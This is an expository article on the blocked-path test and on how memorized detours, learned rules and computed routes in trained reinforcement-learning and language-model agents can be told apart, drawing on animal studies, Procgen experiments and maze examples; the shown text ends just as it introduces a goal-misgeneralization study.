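# Memorized detours in trained AI agents and how to tell them from goal-directed rerouting

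## The blocked-path test and why training history matters

Experimenters use the blocked-path test to find out whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They let the agent settle on a route to some end, close that route, and watch whether the agent gets there another way. Psychologists have run versions of the test on animals since the start of the twentieth century. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, counted at least 127 studies, on at least 96 species, in which an animal has to go round a barrier to reach something it can see. Researchers now put the same kind of obstacle in front of artificial agents, such as programs that play games, steer robots, find routes or write software. The test is more complicated with these agents because they have usually had a lot of practice, which may have included the same obstacle and a way around it.

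A small maze can illustrate the test. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated agents that learned the shortest corridor from a start square to a reward. They then put a barrier in the corridor and placed each agent beside it to try to pass, so that the agent learned about the barrier only from that spot. Back at the start, one kind of agent immediately took the longer way round, while another headed down the old corridor toward the barrier. An onlooker would readily conclude that the first was pursuing the reward and the second was following a habit. That would be roughly right, but only the researchers could know this, because they knew exactly what each agent had learned.

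### A fixed end and varying means

The reasoning behind the test goes back at least to William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move straight toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never move around its edge. Romeo moves just as straight toward Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what happens to be in the way, while Romeo can change his path to reach the same end. James described this pattern as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means to them, as the mark of a mind.

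James also saw that a useful outcome alone proves little, since digestion and plant growth are useful and most people attribute them to automatic mechanism. Physiologists of the time therefore altered an animal's body to see whether it would still produce the same outcome. When they put acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes took this as evidence of purpose. They reasoned that a mere mechanism would not switch feet, just as the right trigger of a double-barrelled gun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty.

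James declined to rule on the argument, but it has a flaw. A gunsmith could add a linkage that does exactly that. Likewise, a frog could have a second wiping reflex that starts whenever the acid stays on the skin. It would then reach the same end by different means, but both means would have existed before anyone operated on it.

Later philosophers refined the criterion but did not fix this problem. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes the version Ernest Nagel defended in the 1970s. Nagel held that a goal-directed system shows plasticity, meaning it can reach its end by several pathways and from several starting points, and persistence, meaning it compensates for disturbances and stays on course. A frog with a spare reflex shows both to some degree, so it still partly meets the criterion.

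### States, policies and perturbations

In AI, the *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what happens next. In the simplest maze, it is the square where the agent stands. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. Researchers write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt at a task.

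*Training* shapes the policy by adjusting the network's weights over many attempts or examples. In reinforcement learning, the adjustments depend on a *reward*, a number that the environment returns after each action (say 1 at the exit of the maze and 0 everywhere else), and actions that lead to more reward become more likely. *Coverage* is how many of the possible situations, and of the ways out of them, training included. A *perturbation* is a change an experimenter makes, such as adding a wall, locking a joint or removing a software package, to see whether the agent still reaches the goal.

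A *language-model agent* is a language model running in a loop with an environment. The model is a network trained to predict text and then usually trained further to carry out tasks. At each step, software describes the situation to the model, the model writes an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model's weights normally stay fixed while the loop runs.

### Two players who make the same moves

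Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), imagined two players of tic-tac-toe. One looks at the board and the rules and runs minimax. This algorithm follows every line of play to its end, assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other player uses a lookup table that lists one move for each possible position. If the table lists the same moves that minimax would pick, the two players can't be told apart by watching ordinary games, however many they play.

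If the rules are reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player takes in the new rules and still plays perfectly. The table player keeps completing lines of three and loses to anyone who is paying attention. For Shah, calling an agent goal-directed means predicting that it will do whatever best serves its goal in circumstances it has not met.

The reversal distinguishes the players only because the table has no entries for the reversed game. If the author had foreseen it and added a second table for games in which three in a row loses, the table player would pass as easily as minimax does, without looking ahead any more than before. Adding that table would not take much work, since tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions. The test therefore depends on the reversed game being new to the player, and an experimenter who does not know what the table contains cannot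 tell whether a pass came from looking ahead or from stored moves.

The maze works the same way. The simplest of the agents that failed there stores one number per square, V(s), its estimate of the reward still to come from square s. After each step to a new square s′ it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here R is the reward just received, α sets the speed of learning, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A stored number changes only when the agent steps through its square. When the agent bumps into a barrier halfway down the corridor, the high numbers near the start therefore stay unchanged, and the agent still walks toward the barrier. Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let this kind of agent solve the problem.

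But the failure depends on what the state includes, which in this maze is only the agent's location. If the agent could see the barrier from the start, and half of its training runs had a barrier in place, "corridor open" and "corridor blocked" would be different states with separate stored numbers. The same habit-bound learner would then take the long way round as soon as it saw the barrier, without planning.

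### Recalled, rule-based or computed

A trained agent that gets around an obstacle may be recalling a route from training. This is a *memorized detour*, which the agent produces because its training contained that detour or a near copy. The detour need not have been common in training. In the experiments of *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), simulated agents learned to navigate an environment where a shortcut was open in only some episodes. Agents trained with the shortcut open in one episode in ten ended up using it about half the time it was available. Those trained with it open in three episodes in ten or more nearly always used it when they could.

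The agent may instead have applied a learned rule for a whole family of obstacles. Although it has never met this particular wall, training on other walls has taught it something like "keep the wall on one side until the way is clear". The navigation agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) had no vision and had to reach a given point in environments that were new to them, so they could not have memorized the paths. Wall-following was among the strategies they had learned. Some learned rules are more flexible and let a network with memory change its behaviour during use in response to what it has just observed, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context adaptation.

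Rules of this sort can look a lot like foresight. *Portia* spiders scan the terrain, then stalk their prey by roundabout routes on which they lose sight of it. Okasha, drawing on work by Louise Barrett, reports that the spider doesn't plan but follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. Others disagree, and Kabadayi and colleagues treat the question as open. They also describe an experiment with robots, which is less open to dispute because people built them. The robots detected a goal behind a barrier, turned away from it, and had to pick one of four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Of 24 robots, 22 picked a correct compartment, about as well as chicks did in the same set-up, although the robots had no preprogrammed map or other internal representation of where the goal was.

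The remaining possibility is a *computed detour*, which the agent works out at the time from what it represents about its surroundings and its goal. The successful agent in the maze did this. It had learned which square leads to which, P(s′|s,a), and from that it could calculate the value of every square under the best choice of actions:

V\*(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V\*(s′)]

When the agent learns that one step has become impossible, it changes one entry in P and repeats the calculation. This gives correct values at the far end of the maze without any new visits.

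These three explanations overlap, because whether an agent computes a route or recalls one can depend on what the experimenter changed. Russek and colleagues also studied agents that use a "successor representation", a stored table M(s,s′) of how much time the agent expects to spend in each square s′ after starting from s. Multiplying the table by the rewards gives the values. If the reward moves, such an agent can find the new shortest path immediately, which looks like planning. But if a corridor closes, the table is out of date, and the agent walks to the barrier as a habitual agent would.

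Living navigators also seem to occupy this middle ground. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) tested 9 rats, 18 people and three kinds of simulated agent on the same 25 layouts of a maze with removable floor sections. Agents with only stored values stayed near their old route and often failed when the new one led away from the goal. Agents that planned did best overall, though they had to explore each new layout before they could plan accurately. The third kind, the successor-representation agent, best matched 70 percent of the human trials and 60 percent of the rat trials. The wall-following agents are also a mixed case, because researchers could decode a surprisingly detailed map of the surrounding free space from their memory. One network may therefore contain both a learned rule and something closer to computation. These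 findings don't settle whether using a memorized detour rules out having a goal.

### Histories the experimenter did not write

People who study animals also worry about practice, but they can control what an animal experiences before a test. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) drew on a study of 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and spent their first week in chambers showing a single virtual object, so the researchers controlled every object the birds had ever seen.

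Even a little uncontrolled experience can spoil a detour test. In *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019) gave pheasant chicks a transparent cylinder with a mealworm inside and counted pecks at the wall as failures to go round to the open end. The birds then had ten trials with a different transparent barrier. For some, it stayed in the same place, so the same movement always worked; for the others, it switched sides. On a second test with the cylinder, birds from the fixed-barrier group pecked about 58 percent less than before, and the others about 4 percent more. The groups already differed on the first of the ten trials, perhaps by chance, and there was no untrained group for comparison, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, ten trials were apparently enough to change a score that many researchers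 treat as a measure of self-control. *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* also traces differences between pheasants to their earlier experience with transparent barriers, and concludes that experimenters must control individual experience. In *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals* (2026), the experimenters instead gave every chick practice with detours and transparent barriers before testing. Either approach is sound, but each requires experimenters to control what the animals experience before the test.

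Experimenters seldom know a trained AI agent's full training history. A game-playing agent may go through billions of steps in simulation, far more than anyone could watch. A coding agent starts from a language model whose training text includes much of the world's public code and many accounts of what went wrong and how people fixed it. Developers of the leading models mostly do not disclose that text, and experimenters usually start their work after training is over.

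Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a version of this problem in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to reach a goal square in a grid written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run, which fully meets James's criterion. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward it. Keys in grid puzzles nearly always open something, and the model very probably met many such puzzles in training. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference to its performance, which is evidence against memory of particular layouts but doesn't rule out a general habit of fetching keys.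 OpenAI published the model's weights but not its training data, so nobody outside the company can check which puzzles the model was trained on.

Controlling only part of an agent's history limits what a blocked-path test can show. In *MemTransfer*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model find items in a simulated warehouse, with records of earlier expert trips to draw on. They blocked a passage that at least one of those trips had used, and always left another route open. The agent kept 39 percent of its open-passage success rate with a written summary of the trips, 45 percent with no record, and 56 to 58 percent with recordings of the trips. The recordings included trips from different starting places, so some may well have shown a route that avoided the block, which anyone with the recordings can check. But the researchers could not control the model's earlier training.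 If an agent has trained only in a simulator, one can at least ask which states any policy could have met there (the reachable states), but nobody can draw up such a list for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

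## How wide exploration can store a detour in advance

A reinforcement-learning agent spends much of its training away from the route it ends up taking, because it has to try other routes to find a good one. Most training methods make it explore by mixing random actions into its behaviour. What it learns while exploring can stay in its policy after it has settled on a route. If an experimenter later pushes the agent off that route, it may land somewhere it has already practised, and its recovery will look as if it had worked out a new route on the spot.

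### Practice away from the final route

Q-learning, one of the most common training methods, shows how this happens. For each action a in each state s, the agent stores a number Q(s,a), its estimate of the reward to come if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After every step it corrects the number:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[R + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

R, α and γ mean the same as in the maze, and s′ is the state where the agent lands. The finished policy picks the action with the highest number in each state. During training the agent usually does this too, but it acts at random with a small probability ε.

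Suppose the best route runs along the bottom of a room, and a random action takes the agent one square up. The agent now has to act from a square off the best route, and each action it tries there corrects the number for that action. If it tries each one often enough, the action that leads to the goal fastest will end up with the highest number. Because of the "max" in the formula, each estimate is based on the best continuation even when the agent's next move was random, so clumsy exploration can still produce correct values. Trainers then usually reduce ε, and the agent mostly stops leaving its route, but the numbers for the other squares remain. If someone later puts the agent one square up, it will head directly for the goal, even though it may not have visited that square for a million steps.

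Many agents also have a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that the training algorithm reuses. It keeps old side trips in the training data after the agent has stopped making them. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table of numbers with a neural network, use one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard method, learns only from the current policy's recent steps, so its data become less varied as the agent's behaviour does.

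Some developers deliberately have agents, including language-model agents, practice reaching a wide range of states. *State2State* (2026) collects states by exploring an environment, then trains the agent to reach them before training it on ordinary tasks. Random exploration worked better than exploration led by a language model, apparently because it went deeper and found more varied states.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

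Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted states by how an agent could reach them. *On-policy* states are those the trained agent meets with more than a negligible probability when it follows its own policy from its usual starting points. *Off-policy* states are those it does not meet this way but some other policy could have met in the training environment. *Unreachable* states are valid states of the same environment that no policy could have met there. In their illustration, an agent starts at a fixed point on the left of a grid and has to move right at every step, so it can never get to the upper left corner, although it could still reach the goal if it were placed there.

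An agent does well in a state if it earns close to the most reward possible and estimates that reward fairly accurately. Doing well counts as *repetition* in on-policy states, *interpolation* in off-policy states, and *extrapolation* in unreachable states.

An agent that stores its values in a plain table can pass the tests of repetition and interpolation if it explores until it has visited every reachable state often enough for all the values to be correct. Witty and colleagues point out that most observers would not say such an agent generalizes, because nothing it learns about one state carries over to another. Only a test of extrapolation would reveal this. An experimenter who has the training environment but no training log can't tell which off-policy states the agent visited, and so has to allow for the possibility that it visited all of them.

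Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that if a policy earns the most reward possible from every state reachable in training, it will also perform optimally in a test that starts in one of them. Any state the agent can get to from there is also reachable, because a policy in training could have reached the starting state and then taken the same actions. The agent therefore never meets a state for which it lacks an optimal action. The proof doesn't involve planning or goals. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, put "generalization" of this kind in quotation marks, because a table that fits only the reachable states would achieve it perfectly.

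### A detour table for a small grid

A simple example is a 4 by 4 grid with the goal always in the top right corner. At the start of each training episode, a program puts a wall on one random square and the agent on another. The agent sees both positions and can move up, down, left or right. It can start on any of the 15 squares other than the goal, and for each of these the wall can be on any of the remaining 14, which makes 15 × 14 = 210 states. One wall can't cut the grid in two, so the agent can reach the goal from every state. A table that stores one action for each of the 210 states is therefore enough to pass every possible one-wall detour test on this grid without any search.

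Suppose an experimenter who knows nothing about the training watches the agent repeatedly walk from the bottom left corner along the bottom row and then up to the goal, with the wall out of the way in the top left corner. On one walk, when the agent is on the second square of the bottom row, the experimenter moves the wall to the third. The agent turns upward and goes around it. It has only used another of its 210 entries, the one for "agent on the second square, wall on the third". Moving the wall mid-walk makes no difference, because the table doesn't record where the wall was before.

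The table contains no states with two walls, because nothing the agent does can add a wall and so it can't have met any such state in training. Two walls can be placed on 14 squares in 91 ways, which gives up to 15 × 91 = 1,365 of these states. In 16 of them the walls seal off either the goal or the agent, but the other 1,349 have a solution. An agent that solves them needs something besides the table, though that could be a learned rule for stepping round whatever is in front of it.

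A developer could enlarge the table to cover every possible arrangement of walls. On this grid, that would take 15 × 2¹⁴ = 245,760 entries, which is very little for a computer. On a 10 by 10 grid, a one-wall table needs only 99 × 98 = 9,702 entries, but a table for every arrangement would need about 3 × 10³¹, and even a program that generates millions of levels could only sample them. A large environment therefore does little to rule out a stored detour if obstacles come one at a time, because it is combinations of obstacles that make the table too large.

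### Moving the agent, adding a visible wall, adding a hidden wall

If an experimenter moves the grid agent to another free square without changing the wall, the new state is one of the 210, and the table has an action for it. Some changes that look like new obstacles only move the agent in this way. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents to cross a small maze along its top row, then put a diversion in the middle that forced them down to the bottom row. The bottom row was already part of the maze during training, so the agents could have explored it then.

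A visible wall, like a visible barrier in the maze, puts the agent in a different state, and the training setup determines whether the agent could have reached that state during training. The agent that trained with one random wall could have reached every one-wall state, while an agent that trained on the same grid with no walls could have reached none of them. Both might take the same path around the same wall, but the table explains only the first agent's success.

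An agent discovers a hidden wall only when a move fails. It then observes the same state as before, so the table gives the same action again, and the agent keeps bumping into the wall. The wall changes the rule for which state follows from which action, P(s′|s,a). The reachability proof assumes that the rules stay the same, so it doesn't cover this test. Witty and colleagues classify such changes as transfer to a new task, not extrapolation, because an agent's old values may now be wrong even in familiar states.

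Unless it gets lucky, an agent has to use the failed move to get past a hidden wall. It can correct its stored values, correct a model of the environment, or remember the bump when it chooses its next move. Using the failed move doesn't prove that the agent computed the detour. If hidden walls were common in training, a network with memory could have learned to try another direction after a failed move. Its next action would then depend partly on its recent history, and it may have practised what to do just after bumping into something in that place.

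### How a network can lose a stored detour

In a table, the numbers stored for a state stay the same until the agent next acts in that state. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on one state can change what it does in others, and a detour learned early may be lost by the end of training.

Suau and colleagues demonstrated this in another small maze. The agent saw a green or purple signal at the start and had to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The shortest paths to the two goals ran through different squares. Once an agent always took the upper path for green and the lower one for purple, it could choose the goal from its location alone and ignore the signal. The researchers then tested the agents with a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. PPO agents improved at this test early in training, then got worse as they settled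 into their usual paths, until many chose the wrong goal.

DQN agents whose replay buffer held the last 100,000 steps kept doing well on the ice, while those with only the last 10,000 got worse. Keeping 10 percent of actions random was enough to prevent this decline in agents with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing 20 percent of actions with random ones also worked in this maze, but such noise did not help in another maze where the agent had to fetch a key. A network that explores widely early in training therefore also needs varied experience near the end.

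*Breaking Habits* (2025), which follows up this work, lists several studies that found the same kind of failure. In one of them, *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), one trained agent controlled a simulated robot and another took over in the middle of a successful run. The first agent's run showed that the robot could reach the handover state and keep going from it. With a simulated humanoid, PPO agents failed 3.9 percent of the time in ordinary tests and 81.6 percent of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often fell when it took over in a different one. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, failure rates stayed at about 10 percent or less.

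Lan and colleagues reduced relay failures by giving agents more practice off their usual path, sometimes restarting training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in its training. For agents trained with soft actor-critic, a method that already rewards varied behaviour, this cut relay failures to less than a third in most settings. It did not worsen performance in ordinary tests or require extra training steps.

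An agent trained with an exploration bonus may not have learned the alternative routes. In *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents given an extra reward for novelty explored a nine-room environment widely at first, but quickly settled on the shortest path and gathered little experience of other routes. Agents trained with a method that expanded practice outward step by step did considerably better on randomly chosen goals but about as well on the main goal, so testing only the main goal would not have revealed the difference.

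### The Amidar experiment

Witty and colleagues applied their partition to a version of DQN that was a state-of-the-art game-playing agent in 2018. In the Atari game Amidar, a player moves along the lines of a grid, scores the first time it covers each line segment, and loses on touching one of five enemies. The researchers wrote their own version of Amidar so they could change the game's contents directly. The agent trained for about 50 million actions, always from the same start.

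For off-policy tests, the researchers let people or other agents play for a while before the agent took over, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game. For unreachable states, they changed the board before play began by removing one to four enemies, shifting one enemy along its track, adding a line segment, marking up to four segments as already filled, or starting the player somewhere else. Moving the player creates an unreachable state, unlike moving the grid agent, because a player who had walked to the new position would have filled segments on the way.

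The agent coped badly with changes to the game. In one example, filling a single segment in advance cut its reward to around a tenth, even though it had less left to do. Filled segments and new starting positions hurt its performance the most. The agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment. It also consistently overestimated the reward it would get from off-policy and unreachable states.

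To check that the changed boards were not simply too hard, the researchers trained a separate agent on each kind. These agents earned 94 percent of the baseline reward with an added segment, 90 percent with new starting positions, 77 percent with filled segments and 74 percent with a shifted enemy, so all four kinds of board were playable. But the agent trained on boards without enemies earned only 14 percent, so a low score on those boards is weak evidence that the original agent generalizes poorly.

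Starting every training game with 50 random actions helped more than any other change to training. It nearly doubled the agent's reward on all the changed boards and when it took over from people. With a shifted enemy, the agent did almost as well as the one trained for exactly that condition. Training for longer slightly reduced performance on changed boards. The random openings added only reachable states, so they can't have included any of the changed boards, and the agent had gained something from them that carried over.

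Later agents trained on a single game were also fragile. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested several kinds of agent on altered Atari games. When they turned the player in Amidar into a paint roller, a DQN agent's score fell from 867 to 71 and a PPO agent's from 1,052 to 271. Turning the enemies into pigs didn't lower the PPO agent's score. People who had briefly practised the original games improved on 13 of 15 altered ones. Each agent had trained on one fixed game, so these failures are evidence about narrow training, not about agents with much broader training.

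### When "already seen" becomes a matter of distance

A table has actions only for the states entered in it, but a neural network returns an action for any input, even a grid with two walls when it has trained only on grids with one. It computes the action from features of the input, and inputs with similar features tend to get similar actions. A network can therefore act correctly in a state it never trained on if that state is similar enough to ones it did train on.

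Whether two states are close depends on the network. Witty and colleagues recorded last-layer activity in the Amidar agent's network and measured how far each test state lay from the training states. The agent did worst on the boards that lay farthest away, those with filled segments or a new starting position, although a filled segment changes only a small part of the screen. States can also be too close together. For the agents on the ice, "green signal, lower path" had become almost the same as "purple signal, lower path", so they chose the wrong goal. A change that looks large to the experimenter may be small for the network, or the reverse. The "near copy" in the definition of a memorized detour therefore has no sharp boundary when the agent is a network.

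This helps to explain why wider practice can improve results even in states the agent cannot reach during training. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which an agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training tasks has a different starting arm and background colour. On the shortest paths, the colour alone is enough to pick the right action, so an agent that practises only those paths may learn to rely on it. If the agent also wanders to the other arms, it sees each colour with several different correct actions, so colour alone no longer determines what to do. An ordinary PPO agent solved all four training tasks but did not reliably cope with a new background colour. One that had practised throughout the cross did much better, although no action in training could have changed the background.

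The Explore-Go method produces this wider practice. At the start of each training episode, the agent explores for a random number of steps without regard to the task. It then treats where it ends up as its starting point and learns the task only from the steps that follow.

Across three papers, Weltevrede and colleagues work toward a harder test in Four Rooms, a grid of rooms connected by narrow doorways. The agent can't move the doorways or the goal, so a new arrangement of doorways is unreachable. In the 2023 experiments, DQN agents trained from 40 starting states, and the researchers varied only how long the agents kept exploring. The agents did about equally well in training, but those that explored longer acted optimally in more of the reachable states and did better both from new reachable starts and with new doorway arrangements. Weltevrede and colleagues later trained agents on 200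 versions of Four Rooms and tested them on 200 unreachable ones. Explore-Go improved the test results of both DQN and PPO.

One competing method explored more of the environment than Explore-Go but did worse on the unreachable versions, and its value estimates were less accurate. An exploring agent often moves on before it has learned how well its policy would do from a given place, so it may store a wrong value there. Explore-Go corrects the value by having the agent pursue the task from each new place. On two simulated control tasks, Explore-Go's advantage was slight and statistically doubtful when the agent received exact positions. When the agent worked from images, the improvement was clear on only one of the tasks.

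An agent that finds its way through a new arrangement of doorways can't be replaying a stored answer for that exact state. But Explore-Go changed only where the agents practised and gave them no new planning procedure, so better performance on a detour that was unreachable in training is not by itself a sign that an agent has started to search for routes.

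## What procedurally generated levels do and do not rule out

Building many new layouts like those in Four Rooms by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a *level generator*, a program that builds levels by making random choices. They train the agent on some of the generated levels and test it on others. An agent that does well on the test levels may still have learned a routine that works only on levels from this generator.

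### How a level generator works

A generator starts from a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. The same seed always gives the same level, and a different seed usually gives a different one. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedurally generated task as a distribution of levels. The levels require the agent to learn the same skill, but differ in things like the layout, the starting position and the colours of objects.

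Many maze generators use Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with a grid of cells walled off from one another, then goes through the inner walls in random order. It removes a wall if no path yet connects the cells on either side, and otherwise leaves it in place because removing it would create a loop. At the end, exactly one path connects any two cells. The generator then adds an agent, usually drawn as a mouse, and a piece of cheese for it to find.

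### From fixed levels to thousands of new ones

Researchers turned to level generators because agents trained on a few fixed levels tended to memorize them. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on a simple version of the video game Zelda, in which the player must fetch a key and leave through a door while avoiding enemies. Agents trained on a single human-made level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level. On three of the four other human-made levels, they did worse than a player making random moves.

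Agents that got a newly generated level in every episode averaged about 4.4 out of a possible 6.9 on other levels from the same generator. They also beat random play on four of the five human-made levels. But in another game, Frogs, where the player has to cross roads and rivers, agents whose levels grew harder as they improved won 57 percent of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-made ones. Justesen and colleagues call this overfitting "on a higher level", meaning that the agents had adapted to the generator instead of to particular levels. This happened even though the generators could make between about 10⁸ and 10²⁴ levels, depending on the difficulty.

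Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training levels an agent needs to generalize to new ones. They built Procgen, a set of 16 games whose generators vary the layout, the artwork and the position and timing of enemies. For each game they trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on *held-out levels*, which are new levels from the same generator. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on their training levels than on held-out ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In a few games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both.

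In another experiment, agents played the same levels in the same order in every training episode, moving on only when they completed a level. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general, even though performance had appeared to improve steadily during training.

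### New seeds are not always new levels

An agent that only replayed stored solutions to whole levels would fail on new ones, so success on new levels rules out that kind of memorization but little else. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that the common practice of reserving a few of a generator's seeds for testing and training on all the rest barely tests generalization beyond avoiding memorization. The survey still recommends this as a standard check, because researchers had often tested agents on the same levels they trained on. It also notes that experimenters cannot control what a level contains by choosing its seed. This makes it hard to verify in Procgen that a test level combines obstacles in a way that no training level did.

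Researchers need to check that test levels are new to the agent. They usually rely on different seeds, as in *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), where each agent trained on 20 levels of the Procgen game CoinRun and was tested on 500 others. This is reasonable for a complicated game, but in a small environment many seeds can produce the same level.

Loop-free mazes are a convenient example because we can count them exactly. A grid of 2 by 2 cells has four inner walls, and the generator removes three, so there are only four possible mazes. On a 3 by 3 grid, it removes 8 of the 12 inner walls. There are 495 ways to choose 8 walls, but only 192 of them connect all nine cells. These layouts are spanning trees, and Kirchhoff's theorem gives their number for any grid.

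If a generator picks each of N mazes with equal probability, the share of them that should turn up in n draws is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

For 10,000 draws this gives:

| Grid of cells | Possible loop-free mazes | Share that training has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 192 | virtually all |
| 4 by 4 | 100,352 | about 9.5% |
| 5 by 5 | 557,568,000 | about 0.002% |

The smallest grid has only 192 possible layouts, so 10,000 seeds must repeat them many times, and an agent could pass a test with fresh seeds entirely from memory. On the largest grid, a test maze is almost certainly new. Kruskal's algorithm makes some mazes more often than others, so repeats are somewhat more common than you would expect from the table, but they are still very rare at 5 by 5.

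Procgen's own mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. Walls take up some of these squares, so the smallest mazes have 2 by 2 cells and four possible layouts. The largest have 13 by 13 cells and more than 10⁷⁰ possible layouts. Some held-out mazes therefore repeat a wall layout from training, although most do not.

### Short rules that solve millions of mazes

On larger grids, the same junctions recur even though whole mazes rarely repeat. Each of a cell's four sides is either open or closed, and at least one must be open, which leaves 15 possible patterns. A 5 by 5 maze has nine cells away from the outer edge, so 10,000 such mazes contain 90,000 inner cells, an average of 6,000 per pattern. An agent that has trained on a tiny fraction of the possible mazes has still encountered every kind of junction many times.

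A rule based only on junctions can be enough to reach the cheese. Suppose an agent remembers which side of a cell it entered by and always leaves by the next open side clockwise, turning back only at a dead end. This is the same as keeping one hand on the wall. Each of the four sides is open in 8 of the 15 patterns, so a table for this rule needs 4 × 8 = 32 entries. In a loop-free maze, the rule takes the agent along every corridor, so it always reaches the cheese, in fewer than 48 moves on a 5 by 5 grid. The same 32 entries solve all 557,568,000 such mazes and would work equally well on a grid of any size.

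A wall-following agent would score perfectly on held-out levels if the experimenter recorded only whether it reached the cheese. Measuring the length of its route would be more informative, because a wall-follower keeps walking into dead ends. But a learned routine can find the shortest route and still depend on a feature that all the generator's mazes share.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, studied a network that receives a picture of a maze and produces a picture of the route, rather than walking through the maze as an agent would. It does this by running the same layers repeatedly. It was trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes of 5 by 5 cells, at most 0.009 percent of all possible mazes of that kind. With enough repetitions it solved every test maze of up to 50 by 50 cells, which looks like strong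 evidence of general route-finding.

When the researchers added loops to the mazes, the network's accuracy fell sharply, and extra repetitions did not help. Its errors matched those of a simple procedure called dead-end filling, which repeatedly closes off dead ends, except the start and the goal, until no others remain. In a loop-free maze, this leaves only the route. A loop has no dead ends, so the procedure leaves it in place, and the network's answers also contained the whole loop. Over about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network gave the same output as dead-end filling 98.8 percent of the time, including when both were wrong.

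Every training maze started at a dead end. When the researchers allowed starts with several open sides, the network solved only 72 percent of mazes at the training size, although dead-end filling would have solved them all. They therefore say that the network had learned dead-end filling only approximately. New networks trained with a small proportion of loops were much more accurate overall but scaled less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer identify a procedure behind their answers.

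Dead-end filling works out a route from the current maze, so a network that does this is not recalling a stored path. But the procedure is reliable only when the maze has a single route, and a blocked-path test needs a maze with at least two.

### Running a detour test in a loop-free maze

Procgen mazes have no loops, so only one route leads to the cheese, and a block anywhere on it makes the cheese unreachable. To run a detour test, an experimenter therefore first has to open an extra wall, which creates a loop and a second route. The generator never makes a maze with a loop, but blocking the first route removes the loop and leaves an ordinary loop-free maze.

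For an agent that has no memory and sees the whole maze, including the block, the blocked maze is just another level, much as the moved wall on the small grid was just another state. The agent can solve it in its usual way, even though it may never have seen that exact layout. The network that imitates dead-end filling would fail while both routes were open but could solve the maze after the block, because the block turns an unfamiliar kind of maze back into a familiar one. An onlooker might well mistake that success for flexible rerouting.

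### The mouse that went to the corner

An agent that copes well with new layouts may still be heading for something other than what the experimenter assumes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) altered Procgen's Maze game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. They trained a PPO agent on 100,000 such mazes for 200 million steps. The agent received a reward only for reaching the cheese, and it learned to do so reliably.

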